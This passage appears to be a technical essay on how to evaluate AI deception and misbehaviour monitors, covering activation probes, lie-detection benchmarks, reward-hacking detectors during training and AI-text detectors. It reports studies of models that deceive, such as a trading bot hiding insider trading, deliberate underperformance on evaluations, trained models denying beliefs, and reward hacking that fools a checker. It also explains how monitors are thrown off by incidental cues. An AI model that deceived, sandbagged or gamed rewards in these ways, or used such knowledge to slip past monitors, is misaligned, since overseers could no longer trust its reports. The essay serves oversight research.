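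The formula assumes that the judges' two rates don't change with the share of lies. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied this share in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages, as the formula predicts, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it.

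### Reading a statement beside its negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, an early method that works on an AI model's activations. It was meant to find what a model treats as true without relying on the model's answers or on human labels.

The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The model reads each separately, and a probe converts its activations into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". First, though, the tester subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply learn to tell the two words apart. Training then looks for the probe that makes this sum as small as possible,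 averaged over many questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could also make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Neither term uses labels for which statement is true.

To answer a new question, the method averages the two estimates of "Yes":

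p = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

The method answers "Yes" if p, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is above 0.5. This happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, so the method makes a forced choice between two matched items. Suppose the probe gives "Yes, cats are mammals" a probability of 0.9 and "No, they aren't" a probability of 0.8. The average of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.55, so the method correctly answers "Yes". But a user who has only the second statement and its probability of 0.8 would accept it.

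Burns and colleagues' method averaged 71.2% correct over five models and ten datasets, while the models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "Yes", averaged 67.2%. When the researchers put misleading wrong answers into the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80% to 71%, but the method's accuracy stayed above 80%. The method therefore recovered information that the model's answers did not reveal.

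The accuracy on single statements would be lower than 71%. If the two scores in each pair are independent, the √2 rule gives about 65%. If their correlation is 0.8, the matched-pair formula gives 57%. A user can often avoid this loss for a short claim by writing its negation and comparing the two scores, but a long answer that misleads by omission is harder to negate.

The training also doesn't determine whether a high p means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on each test set, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would count as 70% correct. They suggest a way to choose the reading without labels, but anyone judging a single statement has to choose it in advance. The probe may also have found something other than truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the difference between "Yes" and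 "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference between the statements need not be the model's knowledge.

### Probes for deliberate deception

Later probes learned from labelled examples. The best known comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training pairs. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one member of the pair and a deceptive person in the other. After each instruction they supply the same factual sentence without its last few tokens, such as "The blue whale is the...". Because only the instruction differs, the probe has to learn the instruction's effect. The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 in tests that included a simulated trading bot that hid its insider trading from its manager, and models that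 deliberately did badly on an evaluation.

This probe is trained on paired examples but judges one answer at a time, by comparing the average score of the answer's tokens with a threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, report that the original work gave a true-positive rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. When they repeated the experiment, they found that the published code had set the threshold using individual token scores, pooled over all the calibration answers, instead of each answer's average. This can make the threshold too low if short answers tend to score high, because short answers add few tokens to the pool. With the threshold corrected, the true-positive rate was 73.2%.

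The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a reader who knew only the AUROC could not tell that the probe misses 27 lies in 100 instead of 4. The correction matters less to someone acting on a flag, because precision falls only from 49% to 43% if one statement in a hundred is a lie.

### Different kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies, using 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models in seven datasets. In this benchmark, a statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. In one dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere.

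Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained a probe much like the benchmark's own and tested it on these denials. Its AUROC was 0.936, which by the equal-variance estimate would mean catching 43% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. At the benchmark's threshold, it caught none of the 139 lies. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks the lies above honest answers to the same kind of hazardous question, whereas the threshold was set on different material, at the level that flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

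Using a separate threshold for each dataset, set to flag 1% of that dataset's honest answers, helps only partly. With these thresholds, the best of six detectors caught 47% of lies on average. Operators could set such a threshold only if they already had honest answers from the same situation.

Another of Al Zami and colleagues' detectors had a high average score but was unreliable on one kind of statement. It flagged 88% of the lies in the same dataset, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 91%. But it was reacting to the wording of a denial, so it flagged 95% of honest denials and almost none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. Its overall false-positive rate was only about 6% because honest denials made up just 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. For a reader judging a single denial, such as "I do not know the answer", the relevant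 false-positive rate is 95%.

The researchers removed this cue by comparing only replies with exactly that wording. They also built a detector from activations recorded while the model gave the same denial to questions it could answer and to questions nobody could. On identical replies by Llama 3.3, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.79. The equal-variance estimate for that score is that the detector would catch 12% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. It did somewhat better on a second model, only slightly better than random directions on a third, and no better than them on the fourth, which had only 34 lies to test.

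Judging a detector by its true-positive rate alone is no safer. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give both measures for a simple probe on a Mistral model, which flags an answer if it gives a probability of lying above 50%:

| What the model lies about | AUROC | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 99% |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% |
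| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 76% |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0% |

The probe caught 76% of lies, but with an AUROC of 0.31 it must also have flagged more than half of the honest answers. If it had flagged fewer, its AUROC would be higher. In the last row, a tester who reversed the probe's scores after seeing the labels would report an AUROC of 0.87. A user with one statement doesn't know which kind of lie to expect, so they don't know whether to reverse the scores.

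When Moustafa and colleagues trained a separate probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, the AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 at the same depth in the model. Probes can thus learn to detect each kind of lie from labelled examples, but a probe trained on one kind often fails on others.

Natarajan and colleagues found similar variation in a probe that used the original honest-or-deceptive instructions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets and averaged 0.689. They then trained probes for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best one for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but making that choice required the labels. In a fairer test, where they knew the type of deception in advance, the probe designed for that type beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. These specialised probes therefore help an organisation only if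 it knows which kind of deception to look for.

### Cues that accompany the lie

A detector can also get a perfect score by detecting something that merely accompanies the lies in a test. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject detected lies about other subjects with an AUROC of 1.000. But every lie followed the same role-play prompt, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

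von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measured how much such a cue can contribute. They had models answer factual questions once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, for instance as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3, a probe of Goldowsky-Dill's kind separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. The researchers then placed both answers after the same in-character prompt, and its AUROC fell to 0.438. The shared prompt had taken away the cue that the probe was using. The yes-or-no probe that did so well on sleeper agents scored 0.549 on the first version of the test and 0.325 on the second.

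Many probes also seem to confuse truth with obedience. In another test, the model has to do a sum and put the answer in square brackets. One reply is correct but in round brackets, and the other is wrong but in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the wrong but obedient reply as more truthful.

Better training data can correct much of this. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples in which the prompt required a false answer, and it scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same in-character prompt. However, they can't be sure they have found all the misleading cues. On another model, an earlier probe did almost perfectly on their three tests for known cues but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

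### When is a false statement a lie?

All of these scores assume that researchers know which statements are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack reliable examples of the most worrying kind, strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. A model that says something false may also be role-playing. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from a standard honesty test, in which a secret service agent has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini told the lie, which the test would count as dishonest, but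 surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Gemini may have sincerely believed it. Testers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and assume the model still holds it in another, so they would mislabel a sincere error like this as a lie.

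Wrong labels distort both pairwise and single-item scores. Suppose 30% of the "lies" in a test are really fiction or sincere errors, and a perfect detector of strategic deception scores them the same as honest answers. Its AUROC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, and it appears to miss 30% of lies. A detector that reacts to role-play could score higher without being able to detect strategic deception. Testing more items, or showing them singly, wouldn't reveal the labeling errors.

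The best reply so far is to look for evidence of the belief in what a model does. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to conceal something, and discarded any response in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Some of these models believe that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. One of them used the feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French. In new situations where gender mattered, the gender-concealing models based on the older Qwen model acted on their belief in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78%. This behavior is hard to explain as a reflex to deny one question.

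Cooney and colleagues admit that this solution is partly circular. Proving that a model holds a belief it denies is a form of lie detection, so their test can include only lies that some method already exposes. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 82%, much higher than the other detectors. But the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the lies, so the test could not have included a model that deceived without writing down its intentions.

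Operators can avoid part of the problem by using detectors to look for falsehoods that could mislead users, without trying to establish intent. Von Klinski and colleagues count a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because it can mislead a user whatever the model intended. A detector of such falsehoods could give auditors useful leads. But even if it scored well on that task, one flag would not be enough to conclude that a model is deceiving people on purpose.

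### Format, rarity and unrepresentative lies

Cooney and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much each cause matters. They tested their version of Goldowsky-Dill's probe on models that prompts had told to lie, and then on their trained liars. The middle row below is the equal-variance estimate, and the other figures are medians:

| | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs ranked correctly (AUROC) | 91% | 75% |
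| Single statements, best threshold (estimate) | 83% | 68% |
| Single statements, actual threshold (balanced accuracy) | 85% | 52% |

A tester who reported the AUROC for prompted lies would publish 91%, while the probe's accuracy on single statements by trained liars is 52%. Of this 39-point gap, the format explains about 7 points, the difference between 75% and 68%. The change of lies explains most of the rest. It lowers the AUROC by 16 points, and it makes the threshold, set on ordinary replies, unsuitable, which costs another 16. The second loss is partly avoidable. A probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?" had the same AUROC of 75% on the trained liars, but a balanced accuracy of 65%. (All the trained liars came from two closely related models, so the division could be quite different elsewhere.)

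The rarity of lies accounts for none of the 39 points, but it affects precision, the share of flags that are correct. With an AUROC of 75% and a threshold that flags 1% of honest statements, the probe catches an estimated 8% of lies, assuming equal variance. About 89% of its flags are correct if half of all statements are lies, but only about 8% are correct if one statement in a hundred is a lie. Rarity can therefore matter more than anything else to someone deciding whether to believe a flag. The number of lies the probe misses depends mainly on how closely the test lies resemble real ones and where the operators set the threshold.

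## When is a pairwise test the right one, and what should be reported beside it?

A pairwise test is a good way to find out whether a detector can tell bad items from good ones at all. It is also the natural test for a detector that will compare pairs of items in use. Predicting how a detector will handle single items requires other numbers as well, most importantly the share of bad items it catches at a stated false-positive rate.

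### What pairs are good for

A pairwise test can measure a monitor's detection ability before anyone has chosen a threshold. This helps most in early research, when a monitor that looks useless may only need a lower threshold, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it judged chat messages.

Pairwise tests also need fewer trials. Suppose a tester wants to show that a weak monitor, with a d′ of 0.5, does better than guessing. For an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 157 single items, 79 random pairs, or 17 matched pairs with a correlation of 0.8. The 79 random pairs contain 158 items, so the monitor gives fewer answers but reads about as much as in the single-item test. The 17 matched pairs contain only 34 items, so they reduce the reading too.

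A pair test can also reveal information that is present in a detector's activations but missing from its verdicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, collected functions (short units of a program) that had a security flaw and paired each with the programmers' fixed version. Six open models classified each function as vulnerable or not, and their verdicts correctly identified the vulnerable version in only 50% to 57% of pairs, counting ties as half. Probes on the same models' activations ranked the vulnerable version higher in 81% to 82% of pairs.

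Simply picking the shorter version as the flawed one does even better, though. It is right about nine times in ten, because fixes usually add code. On pairs of nearly equal length, probes for 67 models still ranked a median of 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that uses only which code tokens appear. Where the fix had removed code, the probes' median fell to 55%. The probes therefore seem to respond to the kind of code that fixes add, which is real information but may have little to do with recognizing the flaw. Cichoń and Dmitruk give no accuracy for the probes on single functions.

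Some real tasks need only a ranking. A company might have an agent attempt a task four times and keep the least suspicious attempt, although this doesn't help if all four are bad. An operator with time to read 50 transcripts a day can read the 50 most suspicious. AUROC is a poor guide even for the operator, because it depends on the order of the whole list and the operator reads only the top 50.

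### Do training runs supply the comparison?

Deshpande and colleagues go further and call comparison the more realistic setting for catching reward hacking. They are referring to training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The model attempts each task several times, a reward function scores each attempt separately, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. A monitor used during training could compare all the attempts in a group, and the clusters of trajectories in their TRACE benchmark imitate such groups.

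In some training runs this would work well. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a Qwen model that made 16 attempts at each programming problem and took a shortcut in 22.9% of attempts on the training problems. If every attempt were equally likely to be a shortcut, fewer than 2% of the groups of 16 would contain no shortcuts, and almost none would contain only shortcuts.

Models cheat far more on some tasks than on others. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in every run of one task, and over 43 times more often on one collection of tasks than on another. When a model cheats this consistently on a task, a group of attempts may contain only hacks. When only 1% of attempts are hacks, 85% of groups of 16 contain none.

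The mix also changes during training. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO learned to fool the automatic checker that rewarded it. Wrong answers that the checker accepted rose from 39% of all answers to 97%. The model gave eight answers to each prompt. If those answers were independent, the share of prompts where all eight were wrong but accepted would have risen from about 0.05% to 80%.

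A forced choice has no right answer when the attempts in a group are all good or all bad. If all are clean, a monitor that has to name a bad one flags a clean one, and if all are bad, it misses all but one. A method that looks for contrasts without forcing a choice can also fail. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a detector that sorts attempts into clusters, and its F1 drops once more than 90% of the attempts are hacks, because the clustering favours groups of similar size. The paper argues that detection matters less by then, since developers want to catch hacking early enough to intervene. That is a fair answer for a developer who watches hacking spread, but it doesn't help with a task on which the model cheats every time from the start.

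TRACE is also an imperfect imitation of a training group. Its trajectories span more than 37 fields of engineering and were generated with a prompt that required an original scenario each time, so a cluster probably mixes unrelated tasks. Deshpande and colleagues also set the share of benign trajectories in advance, so clusters usually contained both benign and non-benign trajectories.

After training, there is often no second version of an action to compare, because a deployed agent sends one email or changes one database. Operators could run the task again to get one, but that costs money, some actions can't be undone, and an agent that always cheats will cheat again.

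### Credit only for two right answers

Pairs can also make a test stricter. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a collection of functions from real software. In part of it, each vulnerable function is paired with its fixed version, and the two share at least 80% of their text. A model judges each version separately and gets credit for the pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one.

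A model that always says "vulnerable" scores zero because it never gets both halves of a pair right. Given 100 pairs, it flags all 100 vulnerable functions and all 100 fixed ones. It scores higher on other measures, with a 100% true-positive rate, 50% accuracy and an F1 of 0.67.

The monitor that gave the two billing programs 20 and 30, and the two remote-access tools 70 and 80, ranked both matched pairs correctly, so it gets both right in a forced choice. Under PrimeVul's rule, with a threshold of 50, it gets both wrong, because it passes both billing programs and flags both versions of the remote-access tool.

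Matching the two versions in a pair raises the forced-choice score but makes it less likely that both separate verdicts are right. For the weak monitor with a d′ of 1, a correlation of 0.8 between the versions raises the forced-choice score from 76% to 94%. With the best threshold, the share of pairs with two correct separate verdicts falls from 48% to 39%, because whatever the versions have in common pushes both verdicts the same way.

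In 2024, GPT-4 got both answers right for 13% of PrimeVul's pairs when it reasoned step by step, while random guessing got 23%. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models in 2026, most of them much newer. The table gives four of their results on 1,000 pairs from several collections, with two simple strategies for comparison:

| | Flags only the vulnerable version (correct) | Flags both | Flags neither | Flags only the fixed version | F1 |
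|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 0.59 |

GPT-5.2 has the same F1 as a model that labels everything "vulnerable", largely because it also tends to flag both versions in a pair. Across seven models and six collections, F1 closely followed how often a model flagged both versions and was nearly unrelated to how often it got a pair right.

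The strict score is also flawed, because a coin toss gets 25%, which is higher than the scores of 65 of the 68 models. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the pairs that a model gets exactly backwards. On this net score, the coin toss gets 0, GPT-5.2 gets 9 and Opus 4.8 gets 16. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model that had beaten Opus on the strict score, falls to about 10. For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% confidence interval for the net score includes zero.

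The net score equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, because a pair with both versions flagged adds equally to each rate and cancels out. A tester could calculate it without knowing which functions belong together. Pairing therefore matters mainly because it selects good functions that are nearly identical to the bad ones, so a model can't do well by flagging whatever looks complicated. PrimeVul's pairs are thus a demanding test of whether a model detects the flaw, but the false-positive rate on freshly fixed functions is weak evidence of the rate on ordinary code.

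The low scores also don't mean that models can't find vulnerabilities. Whether a function is safe often depends on the code around it, which the models didn't see, and Cichoń and Dmitruk had no human scores for comparison.

Scores with the same name can also come from different tests. *TREAT* (2025), a broader benchmark, uses PrimeVul's pairs and four outcomes but shows the model both versions together, so its scores aren't comparable with those from judging each version separately.

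### A test that predicts performance in use

Ding and colleagues also proposed a measure for ordinary code: the share of vulnerable functions that a model misses when its threshold keeps the false-positive rate at or below 0.5%. They used 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 harmless ones, all more recent than the functions they had trained the models on. One model, StarCoder2, classified 97% of these functions correctly, but at the 0.5% limit it caught only 10% of the vulnerable ones. (Always answering "not vulnerable" would also be right 97% of the time.)

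A similar test would suit most monitors. The monitor judges one item at a time. The tester sets the threshold using one set of good items and measures the error rates on another, because a threshold fitted to the test items will look better than it is. The good items should come from real traffic, which includes odd and half-finished work. The tester then reports the true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate, and the precision at several base rates, because operators seldom know the real base rate.

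The tester also has to say how they treat cases where the monitor gives no verdict. GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's samples under PrimeVul's original limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, but always gave one when the limit was 32,768 tokens.

A low false-positive rate takes many good items to confirm. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among n independent good items is

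(1 − f)ⁿ.

For a rate of 1% and 300 items, this is about 5%, which is why 300 good items without a false alarm confirm a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of items has to be 3 divided by the rate, so confirming 0.1% takes 3,000. Each false alarm raises the requirement:

| False-positive rate to confirm (95% confidence) | Good items needed with no false alarms | With one false alarm | With five false alarms |
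|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 10,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 105,000 |

Collecting only the minimum is unwise. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% is well within a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 good items without a false alarm.

Fewer bad items are enough, because testers rarely need to know the true-positive rate to a fraction of a percent. With 100 independent bad items, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points.

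### The example of AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors are a useful example because a false alarm can mean accusing a student of cheating. Good test items are also easy to find, because anything written before late 2022 was written without ChatGPT.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared detectors by setting a cap on false accusations. For each cap, they adjusted every detector's threshold until its false-positive rate on 1,992 human passages was about that low, then counted the AI passages it missed. The passages came from six genres, including news, novels and résumés. These are the results for text by Claude Opus 4:

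| Detector | AUROC, lowest to highest genre | Missed at a 1% cap | Missed at a 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.984 to 1.000 | 14% | 23% |
| GPTZero | 0.963 to 1.000 | 3% | 100% |

The three detectors have almost equally high AUROCs, but at the 0.5% cap OriginalityAI misses nearly a quarter of the AI passages and GPTZero misses all of them.

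GPTZero gives nearly every passage an extreme score. Its false-positive rate is 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and the only way to get below 0.5% is to flag nothing. OriginalityAI ranks passages very well within each genre, but its best threshold is 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés, so one threshold for all genres works badly. An AUROC calculated separately for each genre doesn't reveal this problem.

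Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but 1,992 passages are too few to test it. One false alarm is a rate of 0.05%, and Pangram and OriginalityAI each had one. Even if a detector had none, the test could show only that its true rate was below about 0.15%. They also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, so a detector that meets a cap there may not meet it on new text.

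Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoided that problem by using the default verdicts of the detector versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages. By the rule of thumb, their false-positive rates are probably below 0.6%. But the passages came from 99 authors, five from each. If a detector tends to give all of an author's passages the same verdict, the sample is closer to 99 independent items, and the upper limit rises to 3%.

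Pangram caught all of the AI text written from a simple prompt, and 90% of the text in which a model imitated a particular author. For imitations, these limits give the following worst cases:

| Share of texts that are AI imitations | Precision if 0.6% of human texts are flagged | Precision if 3% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 94% | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 3% |

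The true precision could be much higher, since Pangram may wrongly flag passages far less often than either limit allows. But a teacher who suspects that one essay in a hundred is an imitation can't tell from 495 passages whether a flag is probably right.

The choice of human texts matters as much as their number. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) tested detectors on three collections of human writing: stories, school essays and social media posts. One version of the Zippy detector wrongly flagged 4% of the texts in one collection and 80% in another. No detector correctly classified more than 80% of both these human texts and the AI texts in their main tests.

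Stowe and Patil also ranked 15 public detectors on seven test sets and found that the order depended heavily on the metric. A version of DeTeCtive had the best average rank on F1, at 3.9, but its average rank on AUROC was 10. At the default threshold, Binoculars had an average rank of 2.6 for precision and 11 for true-positive rate. With a threshold that made its two error rates about equal, its average rank was 11.7 for precision and 1 for true-positive rate. Stowe and Patil still consider AUROC valuable in most situations, because it describes performance across many thresholds and leaves the choice of threshold to the user. For student essays, where false accusations do serious harm, they recommend the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

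### One AUROC, several meanings

A correctly calculated AUROC can still be ambiguous. Shin (2026) argues in *Exposure is not manifestation* that an AUROC means little unless the tester also states what the detector was meant to detect, which detector was used, and what form its answers took.

Shin collected 720 chatbot replies. Half came from prompts that encouraged a bad habit, such as flattering the user, and half from neutral prompts. A detector could look for the bad prompt or for the habit itself, and these aren't the same, because only 61% of the replies to bad prompts showed the habit. Shin compared a small model built for auditing with a large general-purpose one:

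| Detector and form of answer | AUROC for the bad prompt | AUROC for the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, numerical score | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Large model, yes or no | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Large model, numerical confidence | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The small model detects the prompt better than the large one when the large one can only answer yes or no. That lead disappears when the large model gives its confidence and is asked about the prompt instead of the habit. The large model detects the habit better either way. But another large AI model labeled the replies that showed the habit, so some of this advantage may come from the two large models agreeing with each other.

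The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict is a single-item score, unlike the AUROC of a numerical score. With only two possible answers, many pairs tie, and counting each tie as half makes the AUROC equal to balanced accuracy. The large model's rise from 0.81 to 0.96 on the habit is therefore partly the gap between single-item and pairwise scores. By the √2 rule, an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to about 89% correct on single items with the best threshold. The difference in format would then account for about 7 of the 15 points, and a badly placed threshold for most of the rest.

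### A checklist for reading a monitor's score

1. **What did the monitor see?** Check whether it judged one item, two or a whole group, and whether it knew that one of them was bad.
2. **What does the number count?** An AUROC from numerical scores is a pair score, and one from yes-or-no verdicts is balanced accuracy. F1, precision and percent correct all change with the share of bad items.
3. **How similar were the good and bad items?** Matching raises a forced-choice score and lowers a score that requires two right answers.
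4. **What counted as bad?** A monitor may have detected the prompt that encouraged bad behaviour, and not the behaviour.
5. **Who set the threshold, and on which items?** If the tester chose it on the test items, treat the result as a best case.
6. **How many independent good items were there?** Divide 3 by that number to get the lowest false-positive rate the test could confirm.
7. **Do the good items resemble your own traffic?** If they don't, run the monitor on a few hundred of your own before relying on the published rate.
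8. **What would the precision be for you?** Work it out for one bad item in 100 and one in 10,000, and count missing verdicts as whatever your system would do with them.
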